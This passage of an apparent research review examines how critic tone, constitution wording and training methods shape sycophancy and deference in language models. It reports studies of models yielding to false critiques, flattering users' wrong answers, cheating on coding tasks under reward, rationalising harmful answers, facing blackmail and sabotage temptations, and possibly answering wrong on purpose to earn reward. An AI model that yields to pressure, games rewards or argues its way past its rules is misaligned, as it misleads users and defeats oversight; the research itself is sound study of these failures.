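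Firm wording could work like the reliable string. If firm statements in the training data usually agree with everything else the model learns, the model might absorb more from later firm statements, including false ones. The experiment gives a hint of this danger, because when the string was reliable 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable string more than true ones with the unreliable string.

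This result calls for caution because the data were artificial, and the effect depended on word order and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. On direct questions about who an alias was, statements with a completely new string led to better answers than those with the trusted one, so the model may have learned distrust of one string more than trust in the other. When the researchers put the statements in the prompt, before the questions, they found no such effect, only ordinary use of the prompt. The mechanism therefore applies best to critiques that the model is trained to write. A critique that serves only as context would have to affect the weights through ordinary learning about how to respond to it.

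Later work is mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as a kind of inference, in which the model concludes that one source is reliable because that would explain the training data. Slocum and colleagues looked for something similar in more natural documents and found that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them had no strong effect on how firmly a model believed a false claim after training. Replacing technical language with lay language weakened the belief somewhat, so a document's style may have mattered more than the standing of the people it cited.

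*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) shows that training can turn a tag into a strong sign of reliability. The researchers trained a model to treat anything inside the tag as true, then used a method that translates internal activity into words to test whether the model registered statements as false. For statements in the tag, the original model scored 0.534 on false facts and 0.007 on true ones. The trained model scored 0.013 and 0.010, so it had almost stopped distinguishing them. Its internal signs of falsehood also weakened for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt. If a model's trained response to a coach's messages spread in the same way, it could affect how the model treats other critics.

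### Deference before any critique training

Gupta and colleagues found that a model can defer even when its training included no critic. Two studies from late 2026 tested open models at successive stages of training to find where this deference begins.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They point out that the rate at which a model changes its answers mixes two quantities. The gap is how firmly the model held its answer, measured as the log-odds of that answer against the one that the claim supports. The push is how much the claim reduces the gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if

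push ≥ gap.

Suppose a pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a particular wrong answer 20%. The gap between their log probabilities is ln 3, or about 1.1. A later version of the model gives them 98% and 0.5%, a gap of about 5.3. If a claim favoring the wrong answer reduces the gap by 2 in both models, only the first changes its answer. Counting changed answers makes the later model look less sycophantic, but it was only more confident to begin with. When the later model favors a wrong answer, a similarly large gap also makes a valid correction less likely to change it.

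In the experiment, training after pretraining made the typical lead of a model's answer 2 to 20 times larger, while accuracy rose much less. The ranking of claims by how strongly they moved the models hardly changed. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the same claim had the stronger effect on both the pretrained model and its released version. Some of these comparisons concerned tone. "I insist the answer is B" generally pushed models harder than "I think the answer might be B", but a claim had less effect when a professor "insisted" on it than when a professor "said" it. The models were therefore sensitive to tone before any assistant training.

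Part of this sensitivity may be a reasonable use of evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, and that credible outside sources swayed them far more often than a user's own belief did.

Giving way in conversation had a different origin. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version abandoned them more often at every level of certainty. When the user named another answer instead, the later versions adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same claim came before the question. All versions of OLMo 2 after pretraining always gave up even the answers they were most certain of. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of such answers, so training doesn't have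 to produce this behaviour. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

The change was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with three model families and three tests of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

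One of the tests measured how often models abandoned a correct answer after a rebuttal.

| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The first column seems to contradict the finding that pretrained models mostly keep their answers, but the two studies used different rebuttals. Yang, Zehr and colleagues escalated from simple disagreement to claims of authority, reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection or a bare alternative. Pretrained models also write many malformed replies, which makes their free-form answers hard to judge. The studies agree better on the later stages. In both, preference training made Tülu 3 yield less, and an OLMo model yielded more at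 each stage after supervised fine-tuning.

These results matter for critique loops because most of the training routes above involve fine-tuning on written examples, the stage where yielding to a bare objection first appeared. Yang, Zehr and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and that the average example was about equally sycophantic in both. Other models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. A model could therefore learn deference from revised answers written by a deferential model, whatever tone the critic used.

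### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tested the three views by training copies of a model with critics that differ only in tone. Comparing a copy trained with a firm critic to one trained with a tentative critic would test the deference view. Two more copies would test whether a model can learn to treat firmness as a sign of reliability. One would have a critic that is firm when right and tentative when wrong, and the other would have a critic whose tone is random. All four critics would have to name the same faults and give the same verdicts. Some of the critiques would have to be false, and the training would have to include examples in which the right response is to keep the answer.

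After training, each copy would receive correct and false critiques in both tones. If the copy whose critic was firm only when right gave in to firm but false critiques more often than the copy whose critic had a random tone, it would have learned to treat firmness as a sign that a critique is correct. The researchers would also have to compare answers in which the copies were equally confident, since training might change the models' confidence as well as their deference. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 20% in how often false critiques make a copy abandon a correct answer, they would need about 900 initially correct answers per condition. They should also train each copy several times to rule out chance differences between runs.

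Researchers could run a first test with fewer resources by using the agents that Zeng and colleagues trained. The action-distillation and correction-only versions trained on the same corrected actions, but only the correction-only version read the coach's message, which came after every mistake. Researchers could send both versions that message after a correct action and count how often each one abandons that action. A higher rate in the correction-only version would show that training with objections only to mistakes had taught it to defer. Researchers could then retrain that version with a tentative message and test it again with both wordings to see how much of the effect came from tone.

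## The wording of constitutions and the manner of the models trained on them

A critic comments on one answer at a time, while a constitution sets the terms on which critics and graders judge thousands of answers. The two can differ in tone, since a critic that follows a principle against preaching may still write stern comments. Researchers have compared models trained on differently worded constitutions, but not models trained with critics that differ only in tone. The constitution comparisons help to show how the wording of a guiding text affects a model's weights, though researchers didn't measure false flips or corrections in any of them.

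### Judgmental models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* reports that the trained model sometimes "became judgmental or annoying" as a side effect of Constitutional AI, so Anthropic added principles about manner. One favours the answer with more ethical awareness "without sounding excessively condescending, reactive, obnoxious, or condemnatory". Another warns against answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive", and a third favours polite, respectful answers without an accusatory tone.

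The models behaved this way in ordinary use, with no critic present, so they had learned the manner in training. Anthropic hadn't wanted this. A constitution written mostly to control what a model helps with can therefore also change how the model sounds.

The cause is less clear. The critiques may have been accusatory, and some of that language may have carried over into the revised answers. The grader may have preferred answers that condemned a harmful request, because condemnation makes an answer look ethical. Reinforcement learning may also have turned a mild grader preference into a strong habit in the model.

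In the original Constitutional AI experiments, models trained too long with reinforcement learning could become overly harsh about harmful requests. They could also add the same comforting phrases to most of their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The grader seems a more likely source of these habits than the critic, because an accusatory critic is unlikely to teach a model to reassure people, but a grader that rewards any display of moral concern could encourage both.

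Anthropic's new principles are also written as choices between two answers, which suits grading better than critique. In the original experiments, rewording the grading principles in this way seemed to make the models less harsh, but the researchers judged this by reading samples. Anthropic gives no figures either. It uses the same list of principles for critiques and grading, so the new ones could have affected the models through either stage. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to reword the principles for one stage and keep those for the other unchanged.

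A judgmental model might not be deferential, since it could lecture a user about theft and also refuse to give way when a critic objects. Anthropic's account supports the claim that training can pass on an unintended manner to a model, but it provides no evidence that training teaches a model to yield.

### General and specific principles

Anthropic also found that one broad principle worked remarkably well, while much longer and more specific ones tended to generalise worse. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) later compared broad and narrow principles in a controlled experiment. A grader chose between the same pairs of answers under two constitutions. One targeted particular traits, such as a stated desire for power, and the other contained only general principles, such as choosing the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity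 would prefer.

The researchers trained a preference model on each set of choices, so any difference between the two came from the principles. The general principles worked nearly as well for some traits, but only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. They did worst on insistence on self-identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time.

Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants with reinforcement learning, using general principles and a wider set of questions. One assistant, trained without helpfulness data, became evasive after about 250 steps. When a user asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it recommended consulting "trusted human experts" and offered to help with simpler matters. None of the nine general principles mentions experts or favours evasive answers. A second assistant, whose preference model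 was also trained on human judgments of helpfulness, did not become evasive.

Kundu and colleagues suspect that the lack of helpfulness data caused the evasiveness. If so, a model's manner depends on its other training data as well as on the wording of its constitution. The assistant was deferential in the everyday sense, but it declined to answer rather than abandoning an answer under criticism.

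### Rules that bind because a document assigns them

A constitution can itself contain an authority cue. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. Three rules forbid dishonesty, gaming evaluations and helping anyone cause serious harm. The other two require preferences that are easy to measure, one for America and one for six listed cheeses.

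The constitutions differ mainly in why the model should obey. The bare version gives no reason. In the assigned version, the rules bind the model "because this constitution assigns them", and a rule with no apparent purpose is as binding as one with an obvious purpose. The value-grounded version derives the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, the model should avoid harm because other countries will adopt American AI only if they trust it.

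Each model first trained on more than 13,000 synthetic documents that described an assistant following its constitution. It then trained on example answers, and finally on rewards from an AI judge that checked each answer against the constitution. The table shows how the models explained their preferences after training and how often they took harmful actions, such as leaking confidential documents, in simulated agent tasks.

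| Constitution | Reason given for the rules | How the model explained its preferences | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | None | Various reasons, including taste | 6.5% |
| Assigned | The constitution assigns them | The constitution requires them | 9.6% |
| Value-grounded | They serve America | They benefit America | 3.7% |

The models trained on the assigned and value-grounded constitutions gave the reasons they had been taught, but the training had rewarded this directly. Some training prompts were questions about why the model held a preference, and the judge accepted only the reason in the model's constitution. A model's ability to repeat a reason is weak evidence that the reason guides its behaviour.

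The original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of cases. The models trained on the assigned and bare constitutions did so clearly more often, but the value-grounded model did not. This is weak evidence that reasons help, because Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, and the value-grounded model had no consistent advantage in their other tests.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, a model earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models trained on constitutions started at 1.4% or less and reached 60%, and after 120 steps they had almost caught up with the original model. Their rates overlapped regardless of which constitution they had learned. Training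 on a constitution without the harm rule slowed the rise about as much, so the delay did not depend on that rule or on the reason given for it.

In the other experiment, the rewards encouraged cheating on programming tasks. The assigned and value-grounded models both learned to cheat, and they differed no more than repeated runs of the same training did. This experiment did not include the bare version.

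Learning a constitution changed how the models reasoned when they broke its rules. They prefaced 92% of their harmful answers to the disguised requests with an argument that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model, given the same rewards, did this for only 34% of its harmful answers. Such arguments were about equally common with all three constitutions.

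The assigned version is the closest any of these studies comes to testing authority, and it changed the model's stated reasons much more than its behaviour. But the authority belonged to a document, and nobody criticised the models' answers. The assigned constitution also requires the model to reject arguments for exceptions, however compelling, so a model trained on it might defer less to a critic who argues for an exception and more to one who cites a rule.

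### Why explaining the reasons helped in other experiments

Two earlier studies found larger benefits from explanation. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) compared rules alone with the same rules plus the values behind them. As Khursheed and colleagues summarise it, the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules to justify breaking them.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then produced new examples using an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to act openly within established rules, and removed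 the instruction before training. The new answers contained more discussion of ethics, and training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of examples but explained itself differently in each. This difference affected the trained model even though the model never saw the extra instruction. A critic could influence a model in the same way when developers discard its critiques and keep the revised answers. But the instruction changed the substance of the explanations as well as their manner, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

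Another experiment comes closer to a critique loop. Users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, and Claude reviewed each draft reply against the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. Training on the rewritten replies brought misbehaviour down to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. Revision guided by a constitution can therefore greatly affect trained behaviour, though Kutasov and colleagues did not vary the wording of the constitution or the tone of the review.

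Several differences could explain why Khursheed and colleagues found so little. They compared three justifications for the same rules, whereas Kutasov and colleagues compared answers with more and less ethical reasoning. In all three of Khursheed's conditions, the model that wrote the example answers first reasoned about the relevant rules. Later, the judge marked an answer as unhelpful if it cited rules or values when the user hadn't asked why, which discouraged the kind of visible explanation that the Claude experiments encouraged.

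The justification may also have been poor. Protecting the reputation of American AI is an indirect reason not to help someone hurt people, and it seems to allow harm that nobody would trace to an American model. A constitution that appealed to concern for the victims would test more fairly whether giving reasons helps.

The tests differed too. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for breaking the rules, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would withstand that kind of training. But those rewards can't explain everything, because the three constitutions differed little on most tests even before them. On the agent tasks, gpt-oss-20b initially misbehaved only 2.4% of the time, which left much less room for improvement than Claude's 22%. Khursheed and colleagues could also have missed a moderate benefit because they used one small model and a single run per constitution.

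### "I am" and "whenever"

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) varied the phrasing of a constitution more systematically. They wanted models to be moderately cautious with their own resources, so that a misaligned AI might accept modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on rebellion. Such a model should take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

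Half of the constitutions state traits as facts about the model's identity, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". The other half describe procedures, using phrases such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control" and then explaining how to weigh the options. Both kinds contain the same formula for valuing money.

A copy of each model acted as a teacher, with the constitution in its prompt. The student, which had no constitution in its prompt, answered questions about risky decisions, and training moved its word probabilities toward the teacher's. The researchers then tested the student on gambles in a format it hadn't trained on. The table shows how often each model chose the option that matched the intended level of caution. The last two columns each average the published results for six constitutions.

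| Model | Before training | "Whenever" constitutions | "I am" constitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44.3% | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.7% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 9.7% | 74.1% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 57.1% | 80.1% |

The "I am" constitutions scored higher than the "whenever" constitutions on all four models, by 23 points on the larger Gemma model and by 4 to 6 points on the others. Each constitution's score covers 600 questions, so a 4-point gap between two of them could easily be chance. The consistency is more convincing, since the "I am" version scored higher in 23 of the 24 comparisons between constitutions that were otherwise alike.

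The choice of model and the amount of training both mattered more than the phrasing. With their best constitution in the prompt, all four models made the intended choice about 85% to 88% of the time, but the Qwen models learned much less of this behaviour through training than the Gemma models did. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens of training and then improved sharply.

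Dhoot and colleagues suggest that "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the model's character that it can apply in any situation, whereas a "whenever" rule applies only when its trigger occurs. The two versions also differ somewhat in content, since the procedures add steps such as checking what the model would give up by avoiding a risk, so some of the advantage may come from the constitutions' content as well as their phrasing.

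This result is relevant to critiques mainly because the student never read the constitution, whose wording affected it only through the teacher's probabilities. The wording of a critique could similarly affect a model trained to reproduce critique-guided answers. But the "I am" and "whenever" versions are equally assured, so comparing them doesn't test firm wording against tentative wording. A constitution also pushes every answer in the same direction, while critiques address different faults in different answers, so a critic's tone might have a weaker effect unless it is the same every time.

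Absorbing a constitution more strongly didn't always improve a model. Another test checked whether the models had become too cautious to accept favourable gambles. The larger Gemma model made the right choice 82% of the time before training, 74% after the "whenever" constitutions and 67% after the "I am" ones. The smaller Gemma model did better on this test with the "I am" constitutions than with the "whenever" ones. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, which the constitutions hadn't called for.

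Such side effects may be hard to remove with a prompt. According to Dhoot and colleagues, *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) found that characters trained from constitutions withstood hostile prompting better than characters set by a system prompt. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for harmful answers, reminding the models of the constitution did not bring back the earlier refusals. If a critique loop taught a model to defer, an instruction to stand firm might not undo it.

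### A factorial test for critics

Dhoot and colleagues used a factorial design, training a model on every combination of the features they wanted to test. Each constitution was written in one of two styles, had zero, two or four worked examples, and either included or left out a table of how the model values different sums. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 constitutions, and all 12 trained models contribute to the estimate for each feature. The table raised the larger Gemma model's average score by 11 points and lowered the smaller one's by 6.

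Researchers could use the same design for the experiment on critics, which has yet to be run. They could vary the critic's tone (firm or tentative), its label (expert or none) and whether it gives a reason for its objection. Training a model on each of the eight combinations would provide, for each factor, four pairs of models that differ only in that factor.

This design would also show whether one feature changes the effect of another. Suppose a firm critic raises the trained model's false-flip rate from 10% to 20% when critics give no reasons, but only from 10% to 11% when they do. The average effect of firmness would be 5.5 percentage points, which describes neither case well. An experiment in which every critic gave reasons would find almost no effect of firmness, while one in which no critic did would find a large effect. The content view predicts this pattern, at least for models that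 can check the reasons.

Dhoot and colleagues also included control constitutions, one of which described the keeper of a small-town mineral collection and didn't mention risk. Training on it raised the smaller Gemma model's score from 9.7% to about 22%, so some of the change in the main experiment may come from training alone. An experiment on critics would likewise need a model trained on the same problems without critiques, because training could change how often a model abandons its answers regardless of the critics' tone.

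Researchers who tested only the Qwen models would have concluded that phrasing has a small effect, and those who stopped training the Gemma models after a million tokens might have seen no effect. A study of critics should therefore cover several model families and measure false flips and corrections at several points during training.

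## Training methods that reward correct revision instead of compliance

In many critique loops, a model sees only criticism that it should accept. Several methods from 2024 to 2026 try to reward the model for responding correctly rather than for complying. They change the reward, filter the critiques, train the critic, or add examples in which the critic is wrong.

### ReCrit: a reward for each kind of change

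Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. When a model revises its answer after a critique, this reward doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from being right both times, or abandoning a right answer from being wrong both times. ReCrit, which Xu and colleagues released in May 2026, bases the reward on how the answer changes after the critique.

One of their test questions is how many signals the carbon atoms of a cube-shaped molecule produce in a type of chemical analysis. In the published case, the model first answered 3. When a user asked it to verify its reasoning, it found a mistake in its symmetry argument and correctly answered 5. The table adds three invented outcomes for the same question. Training compares attempts with one another, so the last two columns show each reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

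| First answer | Second answer | Change | ReCrit reward | Relative reward, ReCrit | Relative reward, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Correction | +1.0 | +1.15 | +1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | Right answer kept | +0.6 | +0.63 | +1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | False flip | −1.0 | −1.48 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | Still wrong | −0.1 | −0.30 | −1.00 |

These weights slightly favour keeping an answer. If a model's answer to a two-option question is right with probability *q*, its expected reward is 0.6*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) for keeping the answer and (1 − *q*) − *q* for switching. Keeping has the higher expected reward once *q* exceeds about 41%, compared with 50% when only the final answer counts.

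The weights also reward a wrong answer followed by a right one more than two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. Xu and colleagues limit this incentive by directing the training mainly at the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3 points on the three benchmarks for the smaller of their two models, but did not fall on any of them for the larger one.

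On questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, ReCrit raised average accuracy after criticism from 38.2% to 51.5% for Qwen3.5 4B and from 45.4% to 55.6% for Qwen3.5 9B. The next table shows what each part of the method added for the 9B model. Its false-flip and correction rates are calculated from the paper's figures, which give changed answers as shares of all questions.

| Version (each adds to the one above) | False-flip rate | Correction rate | Accuracy after criticism |
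|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.9% | 5.1% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 8.3% | 7.1% | 45.0% |
| Reward for each kind of change | 7.3% | 13.9% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted weights | 4.7% | 13.5% | 51.2% |
| More weight on the second answer | 3.6% | 15.2% | 53.0% |
| Separate model picks the final answer | 9.8% | 25.4% | 55.6% |

Before the last step, training had tripled the correction rate and lowered the false-flip rate. This is good evidence that training a model's weights can teach it to correct more wrong answers without abandoning more right ones. The last step adds a separately trained model that reads the question and the candidate answers and chooses one. It raised both rates, and the full system abandoned more right answers than the untrained model. On the biology questions, the full 4B system abandoned 28.6% of its right answers and corrected 23.8% of its wrong ones. It gained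 accuracy there only because three quarters of its first answers were wrong. At those rates, criticism would lower the accuracy of any model that initially gets more than 45% of answers right.

The random mix of opposing, neutral and supportive critiques varied more than the critic's tone, because the opposing and supportive ones also gave different verdicts. The researchers did not report results for each type of critique or train a comparison model on just one type, so the benefit of mixing them is unknown. The critiques also contained no specific arguments, so the model practised rechecking its own work rather than evaluating someone else's reasons.

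### Filtering critiques by the revisions they produce

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (June 2026) describes On-Policy Critique Distillation, in which a weak model criticises a stronger one. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness.

Training then compares two copies of the strong model, word by word, along its first answer. The teacher copy has the critique in its context and the student copy does not. The loss is the average of

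KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities),

so the student learns to answer as if it had read the critique. Since it never sees one, it gets no direct practice in yielding to critics.

The table shows how the filter should treat five invented cases.

| First answer | Critique | Revised answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Names the real mistake | Right | Kept |
| Wrong | Names the real mistake | Still wrong | Removed, though the critique was good |
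| Right | False, and the model yields | Wrong | Removed |
| Right | False, and the model ignores it | Right | Passes the first check, but the rubric should remove it |
| Wrong | Confident, with a false but plausible reason | Right | May be kept |

In the last case, suppose a model chooses B on a four-option question. A confident critic rejects B by citing a scientific law that doesn't apply, and the model switches to D, which happens to be right. The revision is correct, and the critique looks relevant. A model that drops its wrong answer after any objection and picks another option at random will be right a third of the time. The filter doesn't separate these lucky concessions from real corrections. In this method, the student might learn the false reason along with the right answer. If developers used the same filter to select examples that keep the critique in the context, they would reward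 the concession itself.

Removing bad critiques seems worthwhile. In a test without training, the researchers reused single critiques across 16 attempts at each difficult science question. At least one attempt was right for 92.4% of the questions with critiques that had earlier led to a correction, compared with 83.3% with critiques that had led to a false flip and 83.8% without critiques. The researchers selected these critiques by their known results, so a filter would achieve a smaller gap in practice.

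*UniEvo-VL* (2026) provides weaker evidence from image generation. It trained a model on critique-guided revisions without checking the new images. Scores rose steadily from 8.96 to 9.42 out of 10 on one benchmark, but peaked and then slipped on a harder one. On a test of text in images, they ended slightly below the starting point.

Critique distillation raised the strong model's score on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 68.7%. On held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers did not vary the critiques' tone.

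The method is meant for tasks that a weak supervisor can't judge, but its filter requires an answer key or a program that can check whether the revised answer is correct. Without one, developers would depend on an AI judge and its preferences in wording. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes a more demanding judge that reads the critique along with both answers, but its score also depends on whether the reviser followed the advice, so a critic could still score higher by being persuasive.

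### Critics that learn to judge first

*Critique-RL* (2026) trains the critic and leaves the reviser unchanged. It first shows how two simpler rewards fail. When the researchers rewarded a critic for correct revisions, it became too cautious and encouraged the reviser to keep its answers, including wrong ones. When they gave it 1 point for a correction and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer, it became too aggressive and led the reviser to change more right answers to wrong ones. In both cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, but worse at judging the other.

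The researchers therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict on an answer matches the answer key. In the second, the reward is

1 if the revised answer is right + 0.2 if the critic's verdict is right,

minus a penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5 3B scored 36.9% without a critic, 46.1% with the best earlier method and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the earlier method. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy by 1 point on MATH and 2.8 points on another set of maths problems. Dropping the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered it slightly more.

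Better critics make the reviser's deference less harmful, but they don't reduce it. The researchers had already trained the reviser to follow critiques, and now it gets fewer bad ones. How much this helps depends on how accurate the reviser's first answers are. Suppose the critic's verdicts are right 82.8% of the time for right and wrong answers alike. About 11% of the critic's objections would be false if 36.9% of the reviser's first answers were right, compared with about 45% if 80% were right.

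The researchers did not vary the critic's tone, and the second stage, like RCO, could still reward a firm manner.

### When models resist too much

A model that ignores all criticism can't be talked out of a correct answer, but it also won't correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in three small models. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, added a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer, and measured how often the models accepted it. They also measured how accurately Qwen2.5 answered when the user's question contained a mistake.

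| Method | Llama 2, accepted | Mistral, accepted | Qwen2.5, accepted | Qwen2.5, accuracy when misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% | 21.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| SMART, the researchers' method | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% | 50.3% |

Models fine-tuned to disagree with false claims also rejected most true ones. Models prompted to reason step by step accepted most valid suggestions, but users' mistakes easily misled them. SMART did well at both accepting valid suggestions and resisting mistaken ones. It recovered most of the accuracy that Qwen2.5 lost to misleading suggestions, without which the model scored 56.7%.

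SMART first searches for good lines of reasoning, trying more alternatives at points where the model is less certain. It then trains the model on them with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for each step that reduces uncertainty. If a step moves the model from an even split between two answers to 90% for one and 10% for the other, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47. Used alone, the second reward could also encourage the model to become more certain of a wrong answer, so the first is needed to counter it.

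Beigi and colleagues tested one change of wording on Llama 2 trained with SMART. Its accuracy was 51.6% after the challenge "I don't think that's right, are you sure" and 38.9% after "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect". The model's resistance to challenges therefore seems to depend partly on the phrase used in training. The second challenge hedges more but also states the verdict more directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate tone. The valid corrections were always tentative, and the models might have accepted more of them in a firmer tone.

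Training a model both to resist pressure and to accept valid corrections doesn't always improve both abilities. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes yielding to a challenge without evidence from correcting an answer when given evidence. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep right answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, this lowered its rate of yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but also lowered its rate of correction from evidence by 53.7 points. Adding examples of good corrections removed the drop in correction and kept most of the drop in yielding. Across four models and four datasets, however, this combined training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of 16 cases.

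Qwen3 8B already resisted pressure fairly well, but training it only to withstand pressure made it yield more on all four datasets. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive a model's responses to both misleading pressure and valid correction. This fits Lee's earlier result that suppressing a model's tendency to switch answers removed most of its corrections along with its switches from right answers to wrong ones.

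They varied the apparent source of the evidence, but not the tone. When the user presented a reference note as a personal opinion, the untrained models corrected 7 to 15 points fewer of their wrong answers than when the same text appeared as a reference. A model can therefore undervalue a sound criticism because of its source, which is also a failure to judge the content.

### Balanced persuasion

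The most encouraging result on tone comes from an older experiment in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), where two small models discussed trivia questions. The models took turns trying to persuade each other through logic, emotional appeal or establishing their credibility. At each turn, the researchers generated several possible replies and followed the conversation each one led to. A reply scored a point for giving the right answer and further points for right answers later in the conversation.

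They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples of resisting a wrong claim and accepting a right one. The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 70B with those from training on only one kind of example.

| Training | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after "Are you sure?" | Misinformation adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 40.1% | 60.8% |
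| Acceptance only | 65.2% | 55.7% | 85.8% |
| Resistance only | 43.9% | 43.5% | 15.1% |
| Both | 73.2% | 73.4% | 22.7% |

The challenge hardly changed the accuracy of the model trained only to resist, but that model had already lost much of its accuracy. Its results varied widely across three training runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Balanced training kept the model's accuracy and almost eliminated the effect of the challenge.

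After balanced training, whether the model switched answers depended on how probable it found the two competing answers, not on how confident the messages sounded. This suggests that training can teach a model to disregard a confident tone. The varied styles in the training data may have helped, because persuaders used all three and could be right or wrong with any of them. But Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not compare the styles' effects or train a version with only one style, so the variety may not explain the result.

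### Describing the evaluator

Another approach is to accept that a grader will sometimes reward yielding and tell the model so. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B simple addition problems with a user's answers, about half of which were wrong, and asked it whether each answer was correct. A label in the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was.

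Suppose the user claims that 3 + 4 = 8. Rejecting this earns 1 point, while agreeing earns 0.5 points if the label is 33%, 1 if it is 67% and 1.5 if it is 100%. The researchers trained the model on labels in this range, then tested it with a label of 0%, which did not appear in training.

With that label, the model wrongly agreed with the user on 21.6% of problems, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with random labels. These rates appear to be shares of all problems, including those where the user was right. If so, the model without labels agreed with nearly every wrong answer, and the labelled model with somewhat fewer than half. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. The model learned to use the label in six of them and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

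The task may have been easier than it sounds. About half of the training labels were below 67%, where honesty already earned more points than flattery, so the model only had to extend that pattern to a stricter evaluator. Without labels, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so the reward did not push the comparison model to improve.

Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a label may describe the evaluator inaccurately, and that a model may not treat an ideal evaluator as real if it never encountered one in training. They also did not vary tone or include a critic, so applying their approach to a critique loop is an inference. Developers could label a grader as favouring assured wording, then ask the model for answers suited to a grader that doesn't.

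### High-level guidance and copied code

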